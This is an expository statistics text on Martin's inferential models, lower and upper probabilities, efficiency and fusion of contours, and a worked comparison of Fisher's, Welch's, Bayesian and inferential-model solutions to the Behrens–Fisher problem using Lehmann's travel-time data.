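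Regions that are safe for every question can be wide. In Stein's example, with 100 readings whose squares add up to 200, the contour for the 100 true values gives a 90% region of 11 to 626 for their sum of squares, compared with 64 to 144 for the calibrated interval in the previous section. Martin therefore recommends eliminating the other unknowns first and building a new contour for the quantity of interest. In Stein's problem, this brings the region close to the calibrated interval.

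### The fiducial distribution inside the set

Lower and upper probabilities also describe a set of ordinary probability distributions, those that give every hypothesis a probability between its lower and upper values. For the reading of 1.2, the set includes Fisher's fiducial distribution, which is normal and centered at 1.2, so the fiducial probability of 0.885 lies between the lower probability of 0.77 and the upper probability of 1.

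Martin proves that this holds for invariant models in general, the models with the group structure that Fraser used. The set contains the fiducial distribution, which is also the posterior from the right Haar prior. If a model has more than one suitable group, the set contains each group's distribution. It can therefore contain conflicting answers like Mauldon's, and a statistician using the inferential model doesn't have to choose between them.

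For readers who want a single posterior, Martin looks for an "inner probabilistic approximation", a distribution in the set that gives each of the contour's confidence regions a probability exactly equal to its confidence level. With one parameter, a computer can draw from such a distribution by picking α uniformly between 0 and 1, finding the two ends of the region where π(θ) is at least α, and tossing a fair coin to choose an end. For the reading of 1.2, the draws follow the fiducial distribution exactly. In Martin's example of seven exponential waiting times that add up to 14, a fair coin, a slightly biased coin and Bayes' rule with the prior 1/θ all give almost the same distribution.

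Calibration alone does not single out one posterior, because the coin does not have to be fair. If it picks the lower end with probability w, the probability that θ is at most 0 is 0.23w. Changing w can give "θ is above 0" any probability from 0.77 to 1 while every region of the contour keeps its exact probability. Martin prefers a fair coin partly because of the principle of indifference, which also led Laplace to a flat prior. His better reason is that, in large samples, only a fair or nearly fair coin gives the usual normal distribution.

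Martin presents the result as a way to resolve Efron's problem, and it does produce a posterior without a prior. But he acknowledges that a distribution extracted from the contour is an ordinary probability distribution, so it can suffer from false confidence. The guarantee covers regions formed by ranking parameter values as the contour does. For other questions, one has to use the contour itself.

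### How much precision validity costs

A contour equal to 1 everywhere is valid but useless, so contours must also be judged on efficiency. In *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections*, Raner (2026) measures efficiency by concentration risk, the average area under the contour in repeated samples. This equals the expected length of the confidence region, averaged over all confidence levels.

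One of Raner's examples has five exponential waiting times with mean θ. Their total X equals θU, where the noise U has a known gamma distribution with density proportional to u⁴e^(−u). A contour has to rank the values of θ, or equivalently the values u = X/θ. One standard construction ranks them by the density of the noise and another by the relative likelihood, which is proportional to u⁵e^(−u). The ranking with the lowest risk uses the fiducial density of θ, which is proportional to u⁶e^(−u). If the five times average one minute, the results are:

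| Ranking | 90% region, in minutes | Length | Concentration risk compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the noise | 0.60 to 3.31 | 2.72 | 60% higher |
| Relative likelihood | 0.51 to 2.35 | 1.83 | 8.7% higher |
| Fiducial density | 0.41 to 2.10 | 1.69 | Best |

All three regions have exactly 90% coverage and exactly 90% fiducial probability. The first is so long because θ = X/U, which maps a short range of small u values to a long range of θ. Ranking by the density of the noise keeps the region short in u, but the quantity of interest is θ.

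Which region is shortest depends on the scale used to measure length. On a logarithmic scale, the three regions have lengths of 1.71, 1.52 and 1.63, and the relative likelihood gives the shortest. The choice of scale also undermined flat priors, but it does less damage here because a poor choice lengthens the regions without affecting their coverage.

Raner shows that, among contours that match the known noise distribution, the fiducial density gives the smallest regions for a given data set. If the ranking changes from one data set to another, the contour may become invalid and need recalibrating. Recalibrating doesn't always reduce precision. In a model of laboratory measurements with a constant error and an error proportional to the signal, recalibrated contours are more concentrated than the original when the signal is small.

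In an earlier paper, Raner extends the comparison to other penalties, such as the distance between the plausible values and the truth. For normally distributed readings, the usual contour has the smallest worst-case risk for any penalty that depends only on this distance and grows with it.

In large samples the loss of efficiency disappears, at least for confidence regions. Martin and Jonathan Williams proved in 2025 that in regular models the contour approaches a normal shape with the smallest spread that standard theory allows. But the gap between lower and upper probabilities remains for borderline hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis that θ is above a value 1.2 standard errors below the estimate has lower and upper probabilities of about 0.77 and 1, however large the sample is.

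### What a lower probability of 0.77 means

Liu interprets a lower probability as definite support for a hypothesis and an upper probability as the extent to which the data have not ruled it out. If the lower probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation are both 0, the data support neither. A single additive probability cannot express this, because 50% could mean either ignorance or evenly balanced evidence.

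Martin also gives a reason to treat these numbers as beliefs. A true hypothesis seldom gets a small upper probability, so a small one is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. This argument is persuasive for an upper probability of 0.01 but much weaker for a lower probability of 0.77, because validity does not mean that hypotheses with that lower probability are true at least 77% of the time. How often they are true also depends on what share of the hypotheses scientists examine are true.

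A reasonable person's probability that θ is above 0 could also fall outside the range from 0.77 to 1. Someone whose prior for θ was normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 would have a posterior probability of only 56%. The range is for someone with no such prior, and Martin notes that the distributions in the set need not be posteriors from any prior.

The betting game gives the two numbers a more practical meaning. In the statistician Peter Walley's theory, a lower probability is the highest price at which someone would buy a one-dollar ticket on a hypothesis, and an upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. Having separate buying and selling prices removes Paula's advantage against Student's t. With observations of 1 and 5, Peter used to sell her tickets too cheaply, at 50 cents. With the corresponding contour, he sells only at a dollar. He still buys at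 50 cents, but by Robinson's result Paula gains no fixed advantage from that. However, Peter is protected because he refuses some trades, and refusing every trade would protect him just as well.

### Choosing an action

Decisions are harder with two numbers than with one. Martin recommends choosing the action with the smallest upper expected loss, where an action's upper expected loss is its largest expected loss under any distribution in the set. One can calculate this by finding the action's worst loss within each confidence region and averaging over all confidence levels.

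Suppose a regulator has the reading of 1.2 for a drug's effect θ. Approving the drug costs 10 units if θ is at most 0, and rejecting it costs 2 units if θ is above 0. The upper expected losses are 10 × 0.23 = 2.3 for approval and 2 × 1 = 2 for rejection, so the regulator rejects the drug. Under the fiducial distribution, the expected losses are 1.15 and 1.77, so the regulator approves it.

The two upper losses come from different distributions. One puts 23% of its probability at or below 0 and the other puts none there, so nobody could believe both. Martin replies that the rule is reliable, in the sense that the upper expected loss is rarely much more optimistic than the assessment of an oracle who knows θ, and this holds for all actions at once. The guarantee protects against unpleasant surprises, but it doesn't show that caution was worth the benefits the regulator gave up.

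### Is the contour just a p-value function?

The lower probability of 0.77 is 1 minus an ordinary two-sided p-value of 0.23. Martin agrees that his contour is the p-value function of the likelihood ratio test, and that statisticians have long used such functions under names like "confidence curve". In *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, Cella (2026) replies that the contour is a special kind of p-value function because it must reach 1. Without that condition, the upper probabilities need not be coherent, and there may be no ordinary distribution that fits them.

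When a mass that cannot be negative gives a reading of −2, the usual two-sided p-value is largest, among possible masses, at 0, where it is only 0.046. Using these p-values for upper probabilities would give "the mass is not negative" an upper probability of 0.046, even though it is certainly true. The relative likelihood instead compares each mass with the best-fitting possible mass, which is 0, so the contour equals 1 there. Its 90% region runs from 0 to 0.40, whereas the usual 90% interval contains only impossible masses.

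The result is still a little odd, because the more surprising reading gives a tighter limit than a reading of 0, even though the instrument is no more precise. A reading of 0 gives a region from 0 to 1.64. If the true mass is 1, every region from a reading below −1 misses it. Validity limits how often such misses happen but provides no warning to the person who has the reading.

So the objection is right about the individual tests and regions, most of which are classical. The framework adds a way to turn them into lower and upper probabilities for any hypothesis, including those about functions of θ, without losing the error guarantee. Confidence distributions have no general way to do this, as Cox's "snag" showed.

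### New data and partial prior information

Walley's theory implies that starting from complete ignorance means applying Bayes' theorem to every possible prior. But some priors are so extreme that no amount of data can overcome them, so the range of posterior probabilities for each hypothesis stays at 0 to 1. Martin takes this as a sign that Bayesian updating cannot be the right tool when there is no prior information.

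When new data arrive, an inferential model generally has to build a new contour from the complete data set, because the old one can't simply be updated. Cella shows that the standard rules for combining contours don't preserve validity. If two independent studies each give an exact contour, the value of each contour at the true θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The product of the two contours at the true θ is then below 0.05 in 20% of cases. Rescaling the product so that its maximum is 1 makes it a contour again, but does not guarantee validity.

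Cella's solution is to treat the combined function as a new ranking, calibrate it, and then rescale it. For readings of 5 and 3, applying this to the product of the two contours gives a 90% region from 2.41 to 5.59. A contour built from both readings together gives 2.84 to 5.16. Someone who has only the published contours therefore gets a region about 37% longer, whereas a Bayesian who updates one reading at a time gets the same result as from using both at once.

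Like Jeffreys' prior and generalised fiducial inference, the contour also depends on when the researchers planned to stop.

Most scientists know something about θ, even if they cannot state a full prior. They may know only that large effects are unlikely, or that most of a long list of effects are zero. Martin points out that a Bayesian has to turn this partial knowledge into a prior distribution for every aspect of the problem. An inferential model can instead use a prior contour, a function that equals 1 at values of θ that nobody doubts and is lower at doubtful ones. It then multiplies the likelihood by this contour before ranking the values of θ.

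The error guarantee depends on the calibration step. Raner points out that calibrating separately at each θ, as in the formula for π(θ), ensures coverage at every θ even if the prior contour is wrong. The prior contour then affects only how precise the regions are, and Raner leaves open which choice works best. Martin's more general construction also builds the partial prior into the calibration. It can use the prior information more fully, but the error guarantee then depends on that information being correct.

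## One problem, every method: comparing two means with unequal variances

The methods in the earlier sections often give nearly the same intervals, so comparing them requires a problem where the intervals differ. The usual choice is the Behrens–Fisher problem, which uses two independent samples from normal populations to draw inferences about the difference in means, δ = μ₁ − μ₂. The means μ₁ and μ₂ and the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ are all unknown, and σ₁ and σ₂ may be unequal.

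Martin uses an example from a 1975 textbook by Erich Lehmann, who compared travel times to work by two routes:

| Route | Journeys | Mean time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.580 | 2.237 |
| Second | 11 | 6.136 | 0.073 |

Martin labels the last column as standard deviations, but the figures are variances. The five times on the first route were 6.5, 6.8, 7.1, 7.3 and 10.2. Their squared deviations from the mean of 7.58 add up to 8.948, most of it from the 10.2 journey, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 2.237.

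### Why Student's method is not enough

If the two variances were equal, Student's method would solve the problem. It pools the samples to estimate the common variance and uses the t distribution with 5 + 11 − 2 = 14 degrees of freedom. For the travel times, this gives a 90% interval of 0.65 to 2.23. But pooling the 5 irregular journeys on the first route with the 11 regular ones on the second greatly underestimates the first route's variance. If the second route's times did not vary at all, 90% intervals calculated this way would contain δ only 68% of the time.

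The obvious repair is to estimate the variances separately. Let d be the observed difference, 1.444, and let e₁ and e₂ be the standard errors of the two means. Here e₁² = 2.237/5 = 0.447 and e₂² = 0.073/11 = 0.0066. The natural statistic is

T = (d − δ)/√(e₁² + e₂²).

T is not a pivot, because its distribution depends on the unknown ratio σ₁/σ₂, as Thomasse (1973) describes in *Practical recipes to solve the Behrens-Fisher problem*. T has Student's distribution with 4 degrees of freedom if nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first mean, and with 10 if nearly all of it comes from the second. At one ratio in between, it has exactly 14 degrees of freedom. The cut-offs for a 90% interval in these three cases are 2.13, 1.81 and 1.76, and we cannot tell for certain from the data which one applies.

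The largest cut-off always keeps coverage at or above the target, because T is never more spread out than Student's t with the smaller sample's degrees of freedom. For the travel times, it gives an interval of 0.01 to 2.88. The drawback is that coverage rises above the target, to nearly 95%, at the ratio where T has 14 degrees of freedom.

### Fisher's solution

Fisher's answer, in the 1935 paper on the fiducial argument, avoids choosing a cut-off for T. Student's t gives a fiducial distribution for each mean separately:

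μ₁ = x̄₁ + e₁t₁ and μ₂ = x̄₂ + e₂t₂,

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the sample means, and t₁ and t₂ are independent Student variables with n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1 degrees of freedom. Subtracting gives

δ = d + e₁t₁ − e₂t₂.

Once the data are in, e₁ and e₂ are known numbers, so the right-hand side has a known distribution. Fisher rewrote it with an angle R whose tangent is e₂/e₁:

(δ − d)/√(e₁² + e₂²) = t₁ cos R − t₂ sin R.

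The percentage points depend on both sample sizes and on R, so a table of them must be indexed by all three. Fisher credited an equivalent test to W.-V. Behrens, who had published it in 1929. He doubted that the exact test would often differ materially from the simple approximations in common use.

For the travel times, e₁ = 0.669 and e₂ = 0.081. The 95% point of 0.669t₁ − 0.081t₂, where t₁ and t₂ have 4 and 10 degrees of freedom, is 1.434, so the 90% fiducial interval is 0.01 to 2.88.

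Harold Jeffreys reached the same distribution by Bayes' theorem in 1940. Under the prior 1/(σ₁σ₂), the right Haar prior for each sample, the two means have independent Student posteriors, so the posterior for δ is the same as Fisher's distribution. According to Zabell, Fisher cited this derivation without criticism in his 1956 book. He remarked only that Jeffreys and others had introduced new axioms, whereas his own treatment needed none.

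Generalised fiducial inference also returns Fisher's distribution, because its Jacobian again acts as the prior 1/σ, once for each sample.

### Bartlett's objection

With two observations in each sample, one can check by hand Bartlett's 1936 objection that Fisher's test does not have its stated error rate.

Suppose the first sample is 10 and 12, and the second is 1 and 5. The means are 11 and 3, so d = 8, and the standard errors are e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 2. Student's t with one degree of freedom is the Cauchy distribution, so e₁t₁ − e₂t₂ has the same distribution as (e₁ + e₂)t. Half of that distribution lies within e₁ + e₂ = 3 of zero, so the 50% fiducial interval for δ is 5 to 11.

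For comparison, an exact method pairs the observations without regard to their values, subtracts within each pair, and applies Student's t to the two differences. The differences come from a single normal population with mean δ, so the interval between them contains δ exactly 50% of the time, whatever σ₁ and σ₂ are. But the interval depends on an arbitrary choice of pairing. Pairing 10 with 1 and 12 with 5 gives differences of 9 and 7, and so an interval from 7 to 9, while the other pairing gives an interval from 5 to 11.

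Fisher's interval is always the longer of these two, so it must contain δ more than half the time. The same argument works at every confidence level. If σ₁ = σ₂, the longer interval contains δ in two thirds of repetitions and the shorter one in one third. The paired method has exact coverage because a blind choice is equally likely to give the longer or the shorter interval, but anyone who has seen the data knows which one it gave.

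For the 90% fiducial interval, let φ be the angle whose tangent is σ₂/σ₁. The interval misses δ in a proportion

[arccos(a sin φ) + arccos(a cos φ) − 90°]/90°

of repetitions, where a = sin 81°. With equal variances, each arccosine is 45.7°, so the miss rate is 1.6% and the coverage is 98.4%. As one variance becomes negligible, the coverage falls to 90%.

Larger samples reduce the excess. In a simulation by Martin with samples of 3 and 20 and variances of 1 and 2, the 90% fiducial interval had 92.9% coverage. Robinson (1976), in *Properties of Student's t and of the Behrens-Fisher Solution*, reports that the coverage is always above the stated level, which means the interval is longer than it needs to be. He also concludes that no way of betting against the intervals has a positive expected return at all parameter values.

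Fisher first defended the test differently. In 1937 he replied that Bartlett had introduced fixed values for the parameters, which Fisher considered inconsistent with their having a fiducial distribution. Zabell finds this unconvincing because Fisher's original argument had also used fixed values. Fisher dropped this reply when he gave up the frequency standard in 1939. Yates also defended the test in *An apparent inconsistency arising from tests of significance based on fiducial distributions* (1939), calling its shortage of significant results only an apparent anomaly.

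In 1950 Fisher wrote that it had been "obvious from the first" that the test rejects too seldom in repeated samples. But Zabell notes that in 1937 Fisher had conjectured that the test would not always reject too seldom when each sample had more than two observations.

### Welch's approximation

B. L. Welch kept the statistic T and looked for a Student distribution close to its true one. He matched the mean and variance of e₁² + e₂² to those of a scaled chi-squared variable and replaced the unknown variances by their estimates. The degrees of freedom are then

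ν = (e₁² + e₂²)² / [e₁⁴/(n₁ − 1) + e₂⁴/(n₂ − 1)].

For the travel times, ν = 4.12. The cut-off is 2.114 and the 90% interval is 0.02 to 2.87.

The approximation is very good for moderate samples. Thomasse cites calculations in which a test at the 10% level had an error rate within 0.2 percentage points of 10% when each sample had 4 to 20 degrees of freedom. In another calculation, for two samples of seven, the discrepancy was at most 0.4 points. Thomasse recommends the method for samples of roughly 7 to 50, but knows of no really satisfactory approximation for samples of 6 or fewer. Martin's simulation with samples of 3 and 20 supports this warning, since Welch's coverage was only 88.1%. Welch's test is nevertheless the standard choice in software. *A Review of the Behrens-Fisher Problem and Some of Its Analogs* describes a comparison of error rates and power in which Welch's test did best,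 although the comparison used an incorrect formula for a competing test's degrees of freedom.

### When the two samples have the same spread

Fisher's main complaint against Welch's approach concerned samples with nearly equal standard deviations, s₁ and s₂. Suppose that each sample has seven observations, that both standard deviations are 1.871, and that the means differ by 1.9. The standard error of the difference is then 1, and Welch's formula gives ν = 12. The two 90% intervals are:

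- Welch: 1.9 ± 1.782, or 0.12 to 3.68.
- Fisher: 1.9 ± 1.973, or −0.07 to 3.87.

Welch's interval excludes a difference of zero, but Fisher's includes it. Welch's has very nearly 90% coverage over all pairs of samples, but this doesn't hold among pairs in which s₁ and s₂ are almost equal, and anyone can see from the data whether they are.

In those pairs, the common value of s² averages the harmonic mean of the true variances, 2/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). The variance of the observed difference depends on their ordinary mean, (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2, which is larger unless they are equal. The standard error is therefore too small. Working out the distribution shows that T behaves like Student's t with 12 degrees of freedom multiplied by

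(σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2σ₁σ₂).

This factor is 1 when σ₁ = σ₂ and larger otherwise. The resulting miss rates are:

| True σ₁/σ₂ | Welch's 90% interval | Fisher's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 25.9% |

When the sample spreads are equal, Welch's interval misses at least 10% of the time at every ratio of the true spreads, and lower miss rates on other samples offset this. In the earlier betting game, the samples with equal spreads give Paula a semirelevant subset. Fisher made this complaint in 1956 about published tables for a refined version of Welch's test. Those tables have a slightly lower cut-off when the sample spreads are equal, so the miss rate for such samples exceeds the stated level even when σ₁ = σ₂.

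Fisher's interval also misses more than 10% of the time in these samples if the true ratio is 2 or 3. Its 90% is an average over the fiducial distribution for the variances, in which b = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) has density 30b²(1 − b)². Averaged this way, Fisher's interval misses exactly 10% of the time and Welch's misses 13.2%. So someone who accepts Fisher's distribution should be only 87% sure of Welch's interval for these data, even though the rule that produced it has about 90% coverage.

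Whether 87% is the right degree of belief depends on the weights. Large ratios of σ₁ to σ₂ seldom produce equal sample spreads. If σ₁ were three times σ₂, s₁ would exceed s₂ more than 99% of the time. Fisher's weights amount to the prior 1/(σ₁σ₂), which treats the two variances as unrelated. But a scientist who used the same instrument for both samples may be confident that the variances are close, in which case Welch's 90% is nearly right and Fisher's interval is too wide.

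### Why nobody has found an exact test

A more elaborate rule could let the cut-off for |T| vary with the observed ratio s₁/s₂, as Fisher's and Welch's do, with the aim of making the error rate exactly the same at every true ratio. In the 1960s the mathematician Yuri Linnik proved that this is impossible if the cut-off changes smoothly with s₁/s₂. Exact tests based on the means and variances do exist for some pairs of sample sizes, but their rejection regions are too irregular to be useful. Thomasse cites Linnik's work for the difficulty of finding an exact solution that is practical for samples of all sizes.

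The theorem allows at least one exact method, pairing observations, but pairing uses more than the sufficient statistics, and its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of pairs. The theorem also allows rules whose coverage is at least 90% everywhere.

Linnik's result also limits confidence distributions for this problem. The distribution function of an exact one, evaluated at the true δ, would have to be uniform for every variance ratio, so cutting the distribution at its 5% and 95% points would give an exact test. Fisher's distribution for δ is too spread out to be exact. Student's distribution with Welch's degrees of freedom, centred on d, is a good approximate confidence distribution for moderate samples.

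Wilks' theorem gives another approximation, but it is poor with so few journeys. The values of δ with a deviance of at most 2.71 run from 0.30 to 2.58. If the second route's mean were known exactly, which is nearly the case, intervals calculated this way would have only 83% coverage.

### What the inferential model returns

Martin first considers a contour for all four unknowns. It describes a set of distributions that includes the joint fiducial distribution, which yields Fisher's distribution for δ. The region for δ derived from this contour is very wide. Fisher's distribution is overconfident by comparison, but it is still conservative.

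To get a tighter answer, Martin maximises the likelihood over the nuisance parameters for each δ and then calibrates the resulting ranking. The distribution of this ranking still depends on the variance ratio. For the travel times, we can use the limiting case in which the second mean is known exactly. The deviance is then 5 log(1 + t²/4), where t has 4 degrees of freedom, so its 90% cut-off is 5 log(1 + 2.132²/4) = 3.80 instead of 2.71. The values of δ with a deviance of at most 3.80 run from 0.01 to 2.88.

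The table shows these intervals alongside the results of Martin's simulation, which used 10,000 pairs of samples of sizes 3 and 20. It includes the prior from Jeffreys' general rule, 1/(σ₁²σ₂²), which Jeffreys did not use for this problem. With that prior, the posterior is the distribution of 1.444 + 0.598t₁ − 0.078t₂, where t₁ and t₂ have 5 and 11 degrees of freedom.

| Method | 90% interval, travel times | Simulated coverage, samples of 3 and 20 | Average length in simulation |
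|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, Jeffreys (1940), generalised fiducial | 0.01 to 2.88 | 92.9% | 3.26 |
| Jeffreys' general rule | 0.23 to 2.66 | 86.1% | 2.31 |
| Welch | 0.02 to 2.87 | 88.1% | 2.79 |
| Inferential model for δ | 0.01 to 2.88 | 90.4% | 2.71 |

For the travel times, all the methods except Jeffreys' general rule give nearly the same interval. The first route contributes over 98% of the squared standard error, so the problem nearly reduces to Student's t with five observations. The methods differ more in the simulation, where the inferential model's coverage is closest to 90% and its intervals are shorter on average than Welch's or Fisher's.

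That result is impressive, but it is for a single variance ratio. Martin calls the intervals exact, but by Linnik's theorem a smooth rule of this kind cannot have exactly 90% coverage at every ratio. Guaranteeing at least 90% coverage requires calibrating at the least favourable ratio, which raises coverage above 90% at others and lengthens the intervals.

The methods also express belief differently when their intervals agree. For the hypothesis that the first route is slower on average, Fisher's distribution gives a probability of 95%, and Welch's approximation gives 95% confidence. The inferential model gives a lower probability of 90% and an upper probability of 100%.
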